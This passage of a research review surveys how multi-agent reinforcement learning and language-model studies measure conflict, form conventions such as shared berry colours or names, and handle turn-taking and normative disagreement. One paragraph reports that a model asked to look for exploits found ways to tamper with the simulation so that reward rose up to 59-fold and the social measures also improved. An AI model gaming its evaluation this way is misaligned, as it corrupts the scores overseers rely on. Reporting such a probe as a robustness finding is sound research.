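Many later studies deduct points for attacks. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) used a beam that takes 1 point from the attacker and 50 from the target, where an apple is worth 1 point. Their selfish agents fired so often early in training that their rewards were negative. The agents soon learned to fire less often and their scores improved, but they still harvested too much.

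Penalties like these count the damage in the total reward, but they also make the total harder to interpret. Each hit lowers the group's reward by 51 points, so a group that collects 600 apples and lands ten hits has a total of only 90. If it later collects 400 apples without any hits, its total is more than four times as high, even though the harvest was a third smaller. Reporting apples and penalties separately would avoid this problem.

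Penalties also distort the equality measure, which assumes positive rewards. If two agents earn 3 and −2, the formula gives an equality of −1.5. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) reports average equality scores as low as −3.06 in Cleanup, a game in which agents lose points when they remove pollution or attack. Such a score mainly reflects a total reward that is close to zero or negative, and doesn't mean that the group is several times less equal than one in which a single agent takes everything.

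### Measures in studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies use no common measure. Gallego uses Perolat and colleagues' version of peace, the average number of active agents. That score depends on group size. A score of 3.75 is nearly perfect for four agents, but in a group of ten it would mean that more than half were out of play on average. Dividing the score by the number of agents, which gives 0.9375 for the group of four, would make groups of different sizes easier to compare.

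Gao and Ventresca (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior*, instead define an agent's aggressiveness as the number of times it fires in an episode, with the same penalties of 1 and 50 points. They study how agents behave when they are also rewarded for the success of certain neighbours in a social network. A count for each individual is more useful for that purpose than a group average, but it doesn't distinguish an agent that misses 20 times from one that lands 20 hits and makes its rivals lose 1,000 points.

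*α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) also counts zaps, but in worlds where a hit only moves the target to a random starting location. In Cleanup, agents settled at 50 to 100 zaps per episode, and in a harvesting game, most of the learning methods brought the number close to zero. The victim loses only the time needed to walk back, and it may sometimes land closer to the apples. The peace measure would be useless here because agents stay in play however much they fight.

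*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) adds up zaps over the whole of training and also reports apples, cleaning and total welfare. In one comparison, successful zaps rose from 3,300 to 12,000 when an agent could switch to a hostile way of acting. Such a total includes the early fights but can't show whether the fighting stopped, since 12,000 zaps could all fall in the first tenth of training or be spread evenly throughout.

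Agents can also get in each other's way without attacking. *In Trust We Survive* (2026) counts clashes over shared resources per step. Over 30 runs, agents with a mechanism for learning trust had fewer clashes and left more resources on the map than agents without it. The comparison shows the trust mechanism's effect, but the leftover resources don't directly measure the cost of the clashes, because agents that harvest less also leave more behind.

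Some studies have no separate measure of attacks among their main outcomes. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) keeps efficiency and equality but replaces the other two measures with the total work agents do for the public good and how evenly they share it. These measures suit a world where the main problem is free-riding, but they wouldn't show whether an agent earned little because others drove it away or because it was slow. *SocialJax* (2025), a suite of test worlds, has its own metrics of cooperative and competitive behaviour.

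Gallego's results show why it helps to report peace as well as reward. He had two large language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, write programs to control ten agents in Gathering. The models revised their programs after seeing either the average reward alone or the reward together with all four social measures. When they saw the social measures, they wrote programs that divided the map into territories and never attacked, whereas with reward alone they wrote elaborate combat routines that wasted actions.

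Yet efficiency was almost the same with the social measures as without them (4.59 and 4.58 for Gemini, 3.53 and 3.47 for Claude). Either the combat routines barely reduced efficiency or the agents rarely used them. Gallego's main results include efficiency, equality and sustainability but not peace, which would have helped to distinguish these explanations. Peace alone would also have been misleading, because a simple program that sends every agent to the nearest apple and never fires has a perfect peace score of 10 but an efficiency of only 1.29.

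The measures can also fail if agents tamper with the program that calculates them. When Gallego instructed another model, Claude Opus 4.6, to look for exploits, it found five ways to alter the simulated world. Some multiplied the reward by as much as 59 and also improved the social measures.

The table compares the main measures. "Avoidance" means time and apples that agents lose by staying away from a dangerous rival.

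| Study | What counts as conflict | Costs included | Costs missed | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leibo and colleagues | Shots per step with both agents in play | None directly | Aiming, avoidance, harvest forgone | Other apple supplies and time-outs |
| Perolat and colleagues (peace) | Time agents spend removed | Time out of play | Aiming, avoidance, apples lost or saved | Same world with tagging disabled |
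| Agapiou and colleagues | Nothing directly; the score is focal agents' reward | All the focal agents' losses, mixed together | Losses of the other agents | Random and specially trained agents |
| McKee and colleagues | Nothing directly; hits lower the reward | Penalties and lost harvest, mixed together | No cost omitted, but none separated from overharvesting | Groups with other social preferences |
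| Gao and Ventresca | Shots per agent per episode | None directly | Hits, aiming, avoidance, harvest forgone | Agents with no social network or preferences |
| *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* | Zaps per episode | None directly | Walking back, aiming, avoidance | Other learning methods |
| *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* | Zaps during all of training | Number of early fights, but not their price | Aiming, avoidance, harvest forgone | Other pairings of learning methods |
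| *In Trust We Survive* | Clashes over resources per step | None directly | Avoidance, harvest forgone | Agents without the trust mechanism |

None of these conflict measures records who attacks whom. A total of forty hits could come from one agent dominating the rest or from four equals fighting constantly. To calculate something like the rapport measure from Chicken Coop, researchers would need a separate count for each attacker-target pair.

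### Isolating the cost of conflict

The most informative comparison is between groups trained in the same world with attacks enabled and with attacks disabled. The difference in apples collected includes the time lost to aiming, avoidance and time-outs, so researchers do not have to count these separately. When attacks are disabled, the beam should remain available as an action but have no effect. Agents then still have to learn that it is useless, which keeps the learning task as similar as possible.

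This works best in a world like Gathering, where apples grow back at a fixed rate however many the agents take. If a group collects 1,000 apples with attacks disabled and 850 with them enabled, conflict has cost it 150. In Perolat and colleagues' world, the same comparison combines the harm done by fighting with the benefit of having fewer harvesters. A third group could help to separate them. Its agents can't attack, but the program removes them at random, as often as attacks remove agents in the first group. Here are some invented results:

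| World | Apples collected |
|---|---|
| Attacks enabled | 900 |
| Attacks disabled, random removals | 1,000 |
| Attacks disabled, no removals | 800 |

The middle row shows that removing agents gains the group 200 apples and that everything else about the fighting loses it 100. Comparing only the first and last rows would show just the net gain of 100. The middle row doesn't separate the two effects perfectly, because real attackers don't choose their targets at random. An agent that defends a territory removes intruders from the places where they would do the most damage, so some of the benefit of territory would reduce the measured loss of 100.

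Even the group with no attacks or removals doesn't divide the resource peacefully, because its agents still race one another to the last apple. If agents that limited their harvest could collect 1,300 apples without removing anyone, the cost of conflict in the first group, measured against that peaceful division, would be 400 apples. One way to estimate such a benchmark is to train agents to value one another's rewards. In McKee and colleagues' harvesting game, groups of altruistic agents earned an average of 1,553 points, compared with 588 for groups of selfish agents. The selfish agents had mostly learned not to attack by then, so overharvesting probably explains most of the gap.

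Researchers could also disable the beam after training and let the agents continue without further learning. The agents would still aim, fire and dodge, but none would be removed from the game. Any change in the harvest would show the effect of the removals alone. If the agents then resumed learning and their harvest rose, the increase would roughly equal the harvest they had been losing to their fighting habits.

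Training agents without the ability to attack can also reveal the effect of threats that are never carried out. If agents stay in their own territories because intruders would get shot, there may be no shots or removals, and measured peace would be perfect, just as in a group that can't attack. But if agents trained without the beam invaded one another's territories and exhausted the apples, the difference between the two groups' harvests would show how much the threat had helped.

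## Agents that prefer different conventions

Agents can fight over which convention to adopt, as well as over apples or territory. Suppose half of a town wants its weekly market on Saturday and the other half wants it on Sunday. Everyone is better off with one busy market on either day than with two half-empty ones, but each half has a reason to push for the day it prefers. This is the same problem the couple has in deciding how to spend the evening, but between groups instead of individuals.

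### Allelopathic Harvest

In *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020) built a simulated world to study this problem. They called it Allelopathic Harvest, after the way some plants suppress others. In it, 24 agents learn independently on a shared grid with 685 berry plants, split evenly among five colours at the start. An agent gets 2 points for eating a berry of its favourite colour and 1 point for any other. In the standard version, four groups of six agents each have a different favourite, and no agent prefers the fifth colour.

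Berries ripen faster when more plants share their colour, so the agents eat best if a single colour covers the map. An agent can change the colour of an unripe berry with a planting beam, but it can't eat while it plants. It then takes on the colour it planted, so the others can see which colour it has been supporting. A second beam zaps rivals, and one hit removes an agent for 200 of the episode's 8,000 steps. This beam takes 200 steps to recharge, so an agent that never missed could keep one rival out of play almost all the time.

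The ripening formula in the paper's appendix can't be right for raw berry counts. It gives a berry's chance of ripening in one step as 0.0000025b + 0.000009b³, where b is the number of plants of that colour. For the 137 plants at the start, this comes to about 23, but a probability can't exceed 1. Anyone reusing the game should check the released code first. Google DeepMind maintains Melting Pot, which includes a later version of the game.

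*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions in decentralized multi-agent settings* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) gives a simpler ripening rule for a version with 16 agents and 384 plants in three colours. A berry's chance of ripening in one step is 0.0000025 times the number of plants of its colour. Half the agents prefer red, half prefer green and none prefer blue. The table shows how many points an agent would earn in 1,000 steps if the group ate every berry as soon as it ripened, shared each colour equally and spent no time planting.

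| Colour of the plants | Agent that prefers red | Agent that prefers green |
|---|---|---|
| All red | 46 | 23 |
| All green | 23 | 46 |
| All blue | 23 | 23 |
| A third of each | 10 | 10 |

An agent therefore earns more than twice as much under its rivals' colour as under an even mixture. If the two groups left each other's favourite berries alone, each agent would earn 13 points from the mixture, still far less than 23.

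A single agent can't gain by abandoning an established colour. Suppose all the plants are blue and an agent that prefers red turns ten of them red. Over 1,000 steps, it loses 1.2 points because the blue berries ripen more slowly, and it gains at most half a point from the red plants, which produce only a quarter of a berry. Köster and colleagues prove a similar result for their own game, provided that one agent can change only a small share of the plants and doesn't value its favourite colour too much more than the common one.

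### Measuring conventionality

If most of the plants are red, the agents may have agreed on red, or most of them may prefer it. To distinguish the two, Köster and colleagues predict the share of each colour if every agent planted only its favourite. For four groups of six agents, each group with a different favourite, the prediction is 25% for each favourite and none of the fifth colour. Conventionality is the distance between the predicted and actual shares.

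The researchers leave the choice of distance open. The table uses half the sum of the absolute differences, which ranges from 0 to 1. It also shows entropy, the average surprisal of a randomly chosen plant's colour, which is zero when all plants are the same colour.

| Pattern, with four groups of six | Conventionality | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Each favourite colour has 25% | 0 | 2.00 |
| All five colours have 20%, as at the start | 0.20 | 2.32 |
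| One favourite has 58%, the other colours 10.5% each | 0.44 | 1.82 |
| One favourite covers the map | 0.75 | 0 |
| The colour nobody prefers covers the map | 1.00 | 0 |

Agents that never plant anything have a conventionality of 0.20, although they have agreed on nothing. A group scores highest when it settles on the colour that nobody wants, because conventionality measures how far the group has departed from its tastes, not how much it has gained. Failure can also register as agreement. If 20 of the 24 agents prefer yellow, the predicted share of yellow is 83%, so a group that reaches only 58% has a conventionality of at least 0.25.

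Entropy avoids these problems but doesn't distinguish agreement from shared preferences. Köster and colleagues mostly report the colour shares or their entropy, so the weaknesses of the distance measure matter less for the results below than for anyone who wants to reuse it.

### Starting a convention and completing it

A group can fail to establish a convention because its members prefer different colours, or because they all prefer the same colour but leave the planting to others. Köster and colleagues separated these causes by varying the agents' preferences and the colours on the starting map.

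| Colours at the start | Agents' tastes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All yellow | All prefer yellow | Highest harvest |
| All yellow | Four equal groups | Equally high harvest; agents learn not to plant or zap |
| Five, in equal shares | All prefer the same colour | Lower harvest |
| Five, in equal shares | Four equal groups | Lowest harvest, with replanting and more zapping |

The second row shows that different preferences needn't cause conflict once a convention exists. An established colour can even persist when everyone would prefer another. When all 24 agents preferred red but the map started yellow, they didn't turn it red, although a red map would have doubled their reward per berry.

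In the third row, the agents had nothing to disagree about, but they stopped spreading the common colour once it reached about 58% of the plants. More planting would have benefited all of them, but the planter loses eating time while all 24 agents can eat the extra berries. Köster and colleagues link the stopping point to the ripening rate. An agent gives up little food by planting when few berries are ripe, but it gives up more per step as more berries ripen. The same limit applied whether or not an agent liked the colour that was spreading.

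Disagreement stops a group much earlier. With four groups of equal size, agents replanted one another's berries and no colour got far ahead. The researchers then varied the size of the yellow group. Seven runs had much larger harvests than the rest, and all seven had a large share of yellow plants. A large yellow group seemed necessary for such a harvest but didn't guarantee one.

The largest group needn't be a majority for its colour to spread. In a longer run, 11 agents preferred red and the other three groups had five, four and four members. Each group planted its own colour at first. Later the blue group began to plant red, and then the yellow group did too, while the total amount of planting fell. Runs from other random starting points gave similar results. By helping to spread red, the smaller groups gave up the chance of 2 points per berry, but they got more berries.

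These agents don't plan ahead or reason about what the others want. Köster and colleagues call this model-free learning and compare it to habit. They argue that some human conventions may form the same way. Hume's rowers, for example, could find a common stroke by trial and error.

In another experiment, the researchers trained 12 neural networks, five of which preferred red, three blue, two green and two yellow. In each episode, they filled the 24 places by drawing from these networks at random, with repeats allowed. The agents could have learned to notice which preference was most common in each episode and change the colour they supported accordingly, but they didn't.

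However, they had only a weak incentive to learn it. Agents that prefer blue would outnumber those that prefer red in only about one episode in eight, so always supporting red would usually have been a good choice. A fairer test would make each colour the most common favourite equally often.

### Strong tastes and bright colours

A group's size can matter less than how strongly its members prefer their colour. When one group had 16 agents and the other had eight, the smaller group could shift the map towards its own colour if its favourite berries were worth far more to it than other berries. Its members then had more to gain from planting.

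Köster and colleagues also found that groups in which favourite berries were worth 3 points to everyone generally did better than a group in which they were worth between 2 and 5 points, depending on the member. They had expected the mixed group to do better, since the few members who cared especially strongly could take the lead. They suggest that members of a group need to act alike to reach a critical mass. This evidence is weaker than the results on group size because there were only six runs.

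With four equal groups, the researchers made one colour at a time brighter than the rest, and that colour became the most common. Its brightness had no effect on ripening or on the value of the berries, but the agents' networks respond more strongly to bright objects. An arbitrary difference can therefore break a deadlock between groups, much as red and blue labels did in the Hawk-Dove experiment with people. The agents didn't need to realise that the others had noticed the bright colour too.

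### Why disabling the beam helped

When Köster and colleagues disabled the zapping beam, the agents agreed on a colour more thoroughly, with lower average entropy over several independent runs. By contrast, in Perolat and colleagues' world, removing agents protected the apples. In Allelopathic Harvest, eating a berry doesn't destroy the plant, and a removed agent can't help with the planting.

Zapping can still benefit the individual, as in Gathering. When the researchers divided the map into four quarters connected only in the middle, agents zapped each other more. The walls made it harder to escape and forced agents to compete for nearby berries. Different tastes were an important obstacle to agreement, though not the only one. Agents that valued all colours equally also reached much lower entropy than the standard groups, even though they could zap.

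The comparison shows how zapping affected the colours, but not how many berries the agents lost because of it. Berries ripen faster on a more uniform map, so the agents probably ate more without the beam.

### Learning what the group punishes

Some theories of human cooperation would predict the opposite result. Agents could bring the group to agreement by zapping those that planted an unpopular colour or never planted. Ordinary learners have little reason to do this, since the agent that zaps a free rider loses time while the other agents share the benefit.

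Vinitsky and colleagues gave their agents such a reason. Each agent trains a classifier, a small neural network, on a public record of who could have zapped whom, what the scene looked like and whether a zap followed. The classifier predicts whether the group would zap an agent in a given situation. In Allelopathic Harvest, an agent gains 0.2 points for zapping when its classifier predicts a zap and loses 0.4 points for zapping when the classifier doesn't.

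The zap is milder than in the 2020 game. The first hit freezes an agent for 25 steps and marks it. A second hit while the mark remains removes the agent for another 25 steps and deducts 10 of its points.

Nobody tells the agents which colour to plant. Early in training they zap more or less at random, but by chance they may zap planters of one colour less often than planters of other colours. The classifiers learn this pattern, the bonuses strengthen it, and planting the favoured colour becomes the safest choice. The researchers call this a bandwagon effect.

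In 20 runs of Allelopathic Harvest, the most common colour made up more than half of the plants on average, and agents earned more than ordinary learners, even after subtracting the penalties for being zapped. The total number of zaps didn't visibly change. In a second world, where agents choose which of two kinds of pollution to clean up, the classifiers increased both the agents' earnings and the number of zaps. Judged only by the number of attacks, the first world would show no improvement and the second would seem worse.

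The bandwagon doesn't always lead to a good convention. Some groups settled on blue, which none of the agents preferred. In the worked example, replacing blue with red would double the points of half the agents and leave the others' points unchanged, except for the time it takes to replant. But agents that start replanting reduce everyone's harvest at first, and if blue is already the established norm, the others also zap them for it.

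The researchers used the pollution world to test which parts of the design mattered. Agents that learned only from zaps they saw themselves did better than ordinary learners but worse than agents with the full public record. It also mattered that the classifiers stopped learning at a fixed point, because when they kept learning, the group's earnings rose quickly and then collapsed. One possible reason is that once agents stop doing something, the classifiers get no more examples of it and no longer identify it as something the group punished.

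### Rules that serve no purpose

An unnecessary rule could help agents learn to punish by giving them more practice. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement and compliance behaviors* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) tests this in a foraging game with poisonous berries. The poison acts after a delay, so agents have trouble working out which berry harmed them. If other agents punish them immediately for eating the poisonous berry, they learn to avoid it sooner.

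The researchers then added a taboo against a harmless berry. Agents learned to punish violations and obey the taboos faster and more reliably than with the useful taboo alone, and they did better in the middle stages of learning. This is probably because agents see more violations when there are two taboos. Finding and punishing a violator takes the same skill for both, so practice with the harmless berry carries over to the poisonous one.

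An arbitrary rule also has drawbacks, since agents avoid good food and spend time punishing those that eat it. The benefit in the middle stages therefore doesn't show that a group should keep the rule after learning to enforce the useful one. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and several colleagues returned to the subject in 2022 in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*. According to Vinitsky and colleagues, that work used hand-written criteria to decide which behaviour the group disapproved of.

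### Why the results differ

In the taboo experiments, the researchers decided which behaviour was wrong, so the agents had to learn to enforce a rule but not to choose one. Vinitsky and colleagues left the choice to the agents, but gave each of them the same public record and a reward for punishing what the others punished. In the 2020 version of Allelopathic Harvest, agents had neither, so they could zap others for any reason that earned them reward, including for supporting rival colours.

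The two studies of Allelopathic Harvest also made different comparisons. In 2020, Köster and colleagues compared ordinary learners that could zap with ordinary learners that couldn't. Vinitsky and colleagues compared agents that learned from public zaps with ordinary learners, and both groups could zap. Their result shows that agents can use the beam better, but it doesn't show that agents do better with the beam than without it. To test that, researchers would need to train three groups in the same world: ordinary learners with the beam, ordinary learners without it, and agents that learn from public zaps.

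All of these experiments used small networks that learned from scratch, and the two on Allelopathic Harvest date from 2020 and 2021. More capable agents might plant beyond 58%, or notice which colour most of their current companions prefer. For a later contest on AIcrowd, the organisers planned to test agents in four worlds, including Allelopathic Harvest, using scenarios withheld from the entrants, which is harder than meeting the same partners as in training.

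### Agents that never trained together

Agents that train together can push one another towards a common rule, but if two companies train negotiating programs separately, the programs may learn different standards for a fair deal. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when such agents meet. One example is a repeated game in which two players choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. The table gives the row player's payoff first.

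| | Column player picks Bach | Column player picks Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Row player picks Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row player picks Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the payoffs were 3 and 2 for Bach and 2 and 3 for Stravinsky, tossing a coin that both players could see would be an obvious solution. With the payoffs in the table, reasonable principles favor different outcomes. Bach gives the higher total (5 instead of 4), while Stravinsky gives more to the worse-off player (2 instead of 1). A coin toss gives the players 3 and 1.5 on average, and the product of those payoffs is 4.5, compared with 4 for either Bach or Stravinsky. A formula for ranking outcomes, such as by their total, minimum or product, is called a welfare function. Stastny and colleagues use the term "normative disagreement" for cases where agents trained separately follow incompatible welfare functions.

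The researchers used two kinds of learner, an opponent-shaping method and a version of tit for tat that tries to maximise a chosen welfare function and punishes a partner that departs from it. In the prisoner's dilemma and a similar game with coins on a grid, separately trained agents typically cooperated, because there was only one obvious way to do so. In the Bach or Stravinsky game and an unequal version of the coin game, separately trained agents did somewhat worse than agents that had trained together, even when they shared a welfare function, and much worse when they used different ones.

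In the Bach or Stravinsky game, the tit-for-tat agents could keep choosing different concerts indefinitely. They didn't treat a different choice as a betrayal, but they had no way to respond to it. In the unequal coin game, some coins took both agents to collect but benefited one more than the other. An agent concerned with equality sometimes took a coin for itself to make up the difference. A partner that cared only about the total payoff could mistake this for cheating and punish it. Their disagreement about fairness then led to conflict, though neither was trying to exploit the other.

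### Flexible agents and the return of Chicken

To avoid this, Stastny and colleagues gave the tit-for-tat agent a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of one. When its partner does something unexpected, the agent first checks whether another function in the set would explain the behaviour. If so, it picks again at random from the set. It punishes only behaviour that no function in the set explains. In the Bach or Stravinsky game, such agents failed to coordinate only if their sets had no function in common. Making only one of the two agents flexible also helped significantly.

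Random choice works well when the list of acceptable functions is short. If both agents accept the same two functions and keep choosing independently at random until they match, they fail to match once on average. With ten functions, they fail nine times on average, so an agent with a long list should guess which functions its partner is likely to use.

A stubborn partner can exploit a flexible agent. An agent that accepts either concert will always end up at Stravinsky if its partner accepts nothing else. Stastny and colleagues call this a tradeoff between exploitability and robustness. The tradeoff can also be written as a game between the two companies, each of which decides before deployment how flexible to make its agent. The table ignores the rounds that flexible agents lose while finding a match.

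| | Column agent insists on Stravinsky | Column agent accepts either |
|---|---|---|
| Row agent insists on Bach | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Row agent accepts either | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

Flexible agents can settle a disagreement about fairness, but the companies that design them then face another game of Chicken over whose agent will be flexible. If nothing indicates which company should give way, in equilibrium each makes its agent stubborn a third of the time. One pair in nine then has two stubborn agents and fails in every round.

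The experiments also assume that each agent knows exactly what the other gains from every outcome. Real companies may not know this, and they have reasons to misstate their own preferences. If a negotiating program overstates its needs, it could make an unequal deal look fair. As a more general remedy, Stastny and colleagues suggest training agents to discuss which principles to use before they choose an outcome, though the learners in their experiments had no language for this.

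## Language-model agents: deference, turn-taking and shared conventions

Language models can discuss which principles to use, but they usually learn from their partners in a more limited way than the agents in Chicken Coop or Allelopathic Harvest, whose neural networks change with experience. A language model's network normally stays the same throughout an experiment. After each round, the experimenter's program adds the players' choices and scores to the prompt (the text the model receives), and the model bases its next choice on this record. Researchers call this in-context learning. The model loses what it learned this way if the program deletes the record. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) suggests that in-context learning makes a separate numerical reward signal unnecessary, because the prompt already includes what each choice earned.

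An untrained Chicken Coop agent has no information about contests, whereas a language model's training text covers human conventions, many of the games researchers use, and how people play those games.

### Agreeing on a name

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024; journal version 2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether groups of language models can agree on a name without a leader. Their program repeatedly picks two of 24 agents at random, and each of the two chooses one of ten letters as the name. If the letters match, both gain 100 points, and otherwise both lose 50. Each agent sees the results of its own last five rounds. The prompt doesn't mention the rest of the group, and the group gets no reward for reaching agreement.

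Every group consisted of copies of one model, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of three generations of Meta's Llama. Groups of every model except Llama 2, the oldest, settled on a single letter by round 15, with rounds counted across the whole population. Groups of up to 200 agents and groups choosing among all 26 letters also reached agreement.

Some letters became the shared convention more often than others, even when individual agents showed no preference. For Llama 3.1, the researchers traced this through the first few rounds of a version with only two letters, Q and M. In its first round, an agent chose M 50.8% of the time, not significantly different from half. After a match it repeated its letter 99.4% of the time, and after a mismatch it switched 97.3% of the time.

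If agents always followed those two habits, they would never reach agreement. When an agent that chose Q meets one that chose M, each switches to the other's letter, so the number of agents using each letter stays the same. Agreement therefore depends on the exceptions, and Llama 3.1's exceptions favour M. After a match on M and then a mismatch, an agent stays with M 15.9% of the time, compared with 6.4% for the same sequence with Q. When the mismatch is between two such agents, one using M and the other Q, their next choices include an average of 1.095 Ms instead of one. These small shifts add up, so a group can develop a bias that no test of a single agent's first choice would reveal.

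Individual agents can be biased too. When Flint Ashery and colleagues let agents choose from the whole alphabet, groups always settled on A, because training had led nearly every agent to choose A from the start.

The researchers also tested how easily a group that had settled on one letter would switch to the other. They added "committed" agents that always chose the other letter. The share of committed agents needed to convert the whole group ranged from 2% with Llama 3 (one agent in a group of 48) to 67% with Llama 2. A letter that groups tended to favour was harder to replace, and some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the less favoured letter without any committed agents. In comparable experiments with people, the threshold was about 25%.

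*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reran the naming game with more models. Two models gave up their convention when 20% of the agents were committed to another, and five did so only at 30% or more. Two kept theirs at every share tested, and two others never formed a convention. A threshold measured in one model therefore doesn't reliably predict the threshold in another.

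In the naming game, both agents always get the same score and no letter is worth more than another, so no agent loses by agreeing. Lewis's account fits conventions of this kind best. The game can't show how language models settle who yields in a contest, where the committed agents would gain if the others gave way and the others would have a reason to resist.

Agents with no shared record find it harder to agree, even when their interests don't conflict. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), two copies of the same model needed a code for signalling to each other. Revealing the information openly was penalized, so the agents made up arbitrary codes, and each described its own as the "natural" one. They coordinated less well when told that their partner was the same model, although this should have helped if the model had a consistent idea of what was natural. Having the same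 training was therefore not enough to give them a common code. Different training may be a further obstacle. According to *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), people and language models each form conventions among themselves in a game of describing abstract shapes, but not with each other.

### MAD Chairs

Santos-Lang and Homan (2025), in *MAD Chairs*, propose a game in which somebody has to lose each round because there are more players than chairs. Everyone picks a chair at the same time, and a player wins the round only if nobody else picked the same chair. With five players and four chairs, at most three can win, because the other two have to share the fourth chair. The game repeats indefinitely.

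Players can decide who loses by keeping a record of past wins. Roughly, a player that wins while others lose owes them a favour. Under what Santos-Lang and Homan call the caste strategy, the players that owe the most get their own chairs and those that owe the least share the last one, so the same players keep winning. Under the turn-taking strategy, the players that are owed the most get their own chairs and recent winners share. Players can also gang up on one player, which the two researchers call gaslighting. Each round, the gang member that would have lost goes to the victim's chair, so the victim never wins and looks incapable of learning the rules.

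| Strategy, with five players and four chairs | Winners per round | How often each player wins |
|---|---|---|
| Caste | 3 | Three always, two never |
| Turn-taking | 3 | Each 60% of the time |
| Gaslighting by four players | 3 | Four 75% of the time, one never |

Once everyone follows the caste strategy, no player gains by being the only one to abandon it. A winner that moves to another chair collides with its occupant, and a loser that moves to a winner's chair still loses. The same holds in each round of turn-taking, where a player that refuses to wait also damages its claim to future wins. Both strategies can therefore last, as rank and turn-taking can in Hawk-Dove, although a loser in MAD Chairs risks nothing by colliding with a winner.

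Two losers acting together could upset a caste order. If one of them moves to a winner's chair, that winner loses, and the other loser wins because it is now alone on the last chair. If the two took turns moving, each could win half the time until the others responded. Santos-Lang and Homan describe a related tactic, "haunting", in which a player follows another to its chair to force repayment of a debt.

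The two researchers also claim to prove that turn-taking beats a caste order. The key step uses the fact that the lowest-ranked player in a caste order would do better if everyone took turns. But that player can't bring this about by changing only its own behaviour, and the proof assumes that the other players who aren't taking turns would follow. The top three players have no reason to follow, since they would go from winning every round to winning 60% of them. The proof is therefore more convincing about who would prefer turn-taking than about whether a caste order would collapse.

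Santos-Lang and Homan then described three past rounds to five language models and asked each to recommend the next moves for all five players. Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed the caste strategy. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking proposed a fixed rotation, in which the players move off the losing chair one by one. GPT-4o mini and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview recommended moves that didn't produce the largest possible number of winners. DeepSeek-V3 devised a rule but couldn't justify it convincingly.

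These tests were preliminary, and no agents competed in them. One model advised all five players and wasn't trying to win a chair itself. A model that recommends a rotation as an adviser might not give up its turn as a player. The researchers call Claude's and Gemini's solutions suboptimal, but the caste strategy produces as many winners per round as turn-taking and is worse only in how it distributes the wins.

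### GPT-4 and a partner that takes turns

In Battle of the Sexes, each player has something to lose. It is the Bach or Stravinsky game with mirrored payoffs, so each player favours a different event. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023; published in a journal in 2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play ten rounds against one another and against simple programs. One program alternated between the events, as people often learn to do.

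GPT-4 kept choosing its favourite event, so it met the alternating partner only every other round. If each player's favourite is worth 2 units and the other event 1, GPT-4 would earn 10 units over ten rounds and its partner 5. If they alternated together, each would earn 15. Changing the labels, the order of the options or the payoffs didn't make GPT-4 alternate.

In this game, insisting would earn GPT-4 up to 20 units if its partner learned to yield, as it does for Bully against a follower. But this partner never yielded for long, and GPT-4 could predict its moves but didn't use the predictions when choosing its own. When the researchers asked it to predict the partner's next move, GPT-4 got the pattern right from round 5 onward, and from round 3 when the prompt presented it as an outside observer.

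The method may have contributed to GPT-4's failure to alternate. Akata and colleagues limited each answer to one token, roughly a word or part of a word, so GPT-4 couldn't write out any reasoning before choosing. When they asked it to predict its partner's move before choosing its own, it began to alternate from round 6. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which calls this prompt "Social Chain-of-Thought", adds that it made human participants more likely to think they were playing with another person. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) treats GPT-4's failure as an early sign that better reasoning doesn't guarantee better results for a group. The prediction test is evidence against that reading, since GPT-4 coordinated better when it had to reason about its partner.

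Many newer models write out their reasoning by default, so the finding that GPT-4 is stubborn may be out of date. The broadest recent test is *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), which covers 25 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 38 games, including Battle of the Sexes and Chicken. The models' coordination rates were between 0.62 and 0.85. However, these rates combine several games, some of which involve no conflict over which outcome to choose. They also don't show whether a pair took turns or the same player always got its preferred outcome.

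Models differed much more in other games. In the prisoner's dilemma and similar games, the share of cooperative choices ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and it changed sharply between generations from the same company. If turn-taking varies as much, one model's result won't generalize to the others. Affonso has published every decision, so anyone could apply an alternation measure such as CALT to the Battle of the Sexes games. For the nine most advanced models, though, the data include only one trial in each game against each fixed strategy, and no games between these models.

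Letting language models talk before they choose does not always help them coordinate. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025), messages improved coordination in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but in Battle of the Sexes, pairs that could send messages coordinated less than pairs that couldn't. The results varied widely between models and between Arabic, English and Vietnamese, and the researchers ran fewer trials of Battle of the Sexes to save computing costs. Still, players can use messages to argue for the outcome they prefer as well as to propose taking turns.

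### Senior and junior models

An experimenter can also tell the models their ranks. Emilio Barkett's master's thesis, *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, adapts a 1970s experiment in which American airmen gave way more often to partners they believed were officers. In Barkett's version, two models read the same film review and rate how positive it is, from 0 to 1. Each then sees a description of its partner and the partner's rating, and can revise its own rating. Barkett measures deference as the share of trials in which a model moves its rating more than 0.01 towards its partner's.

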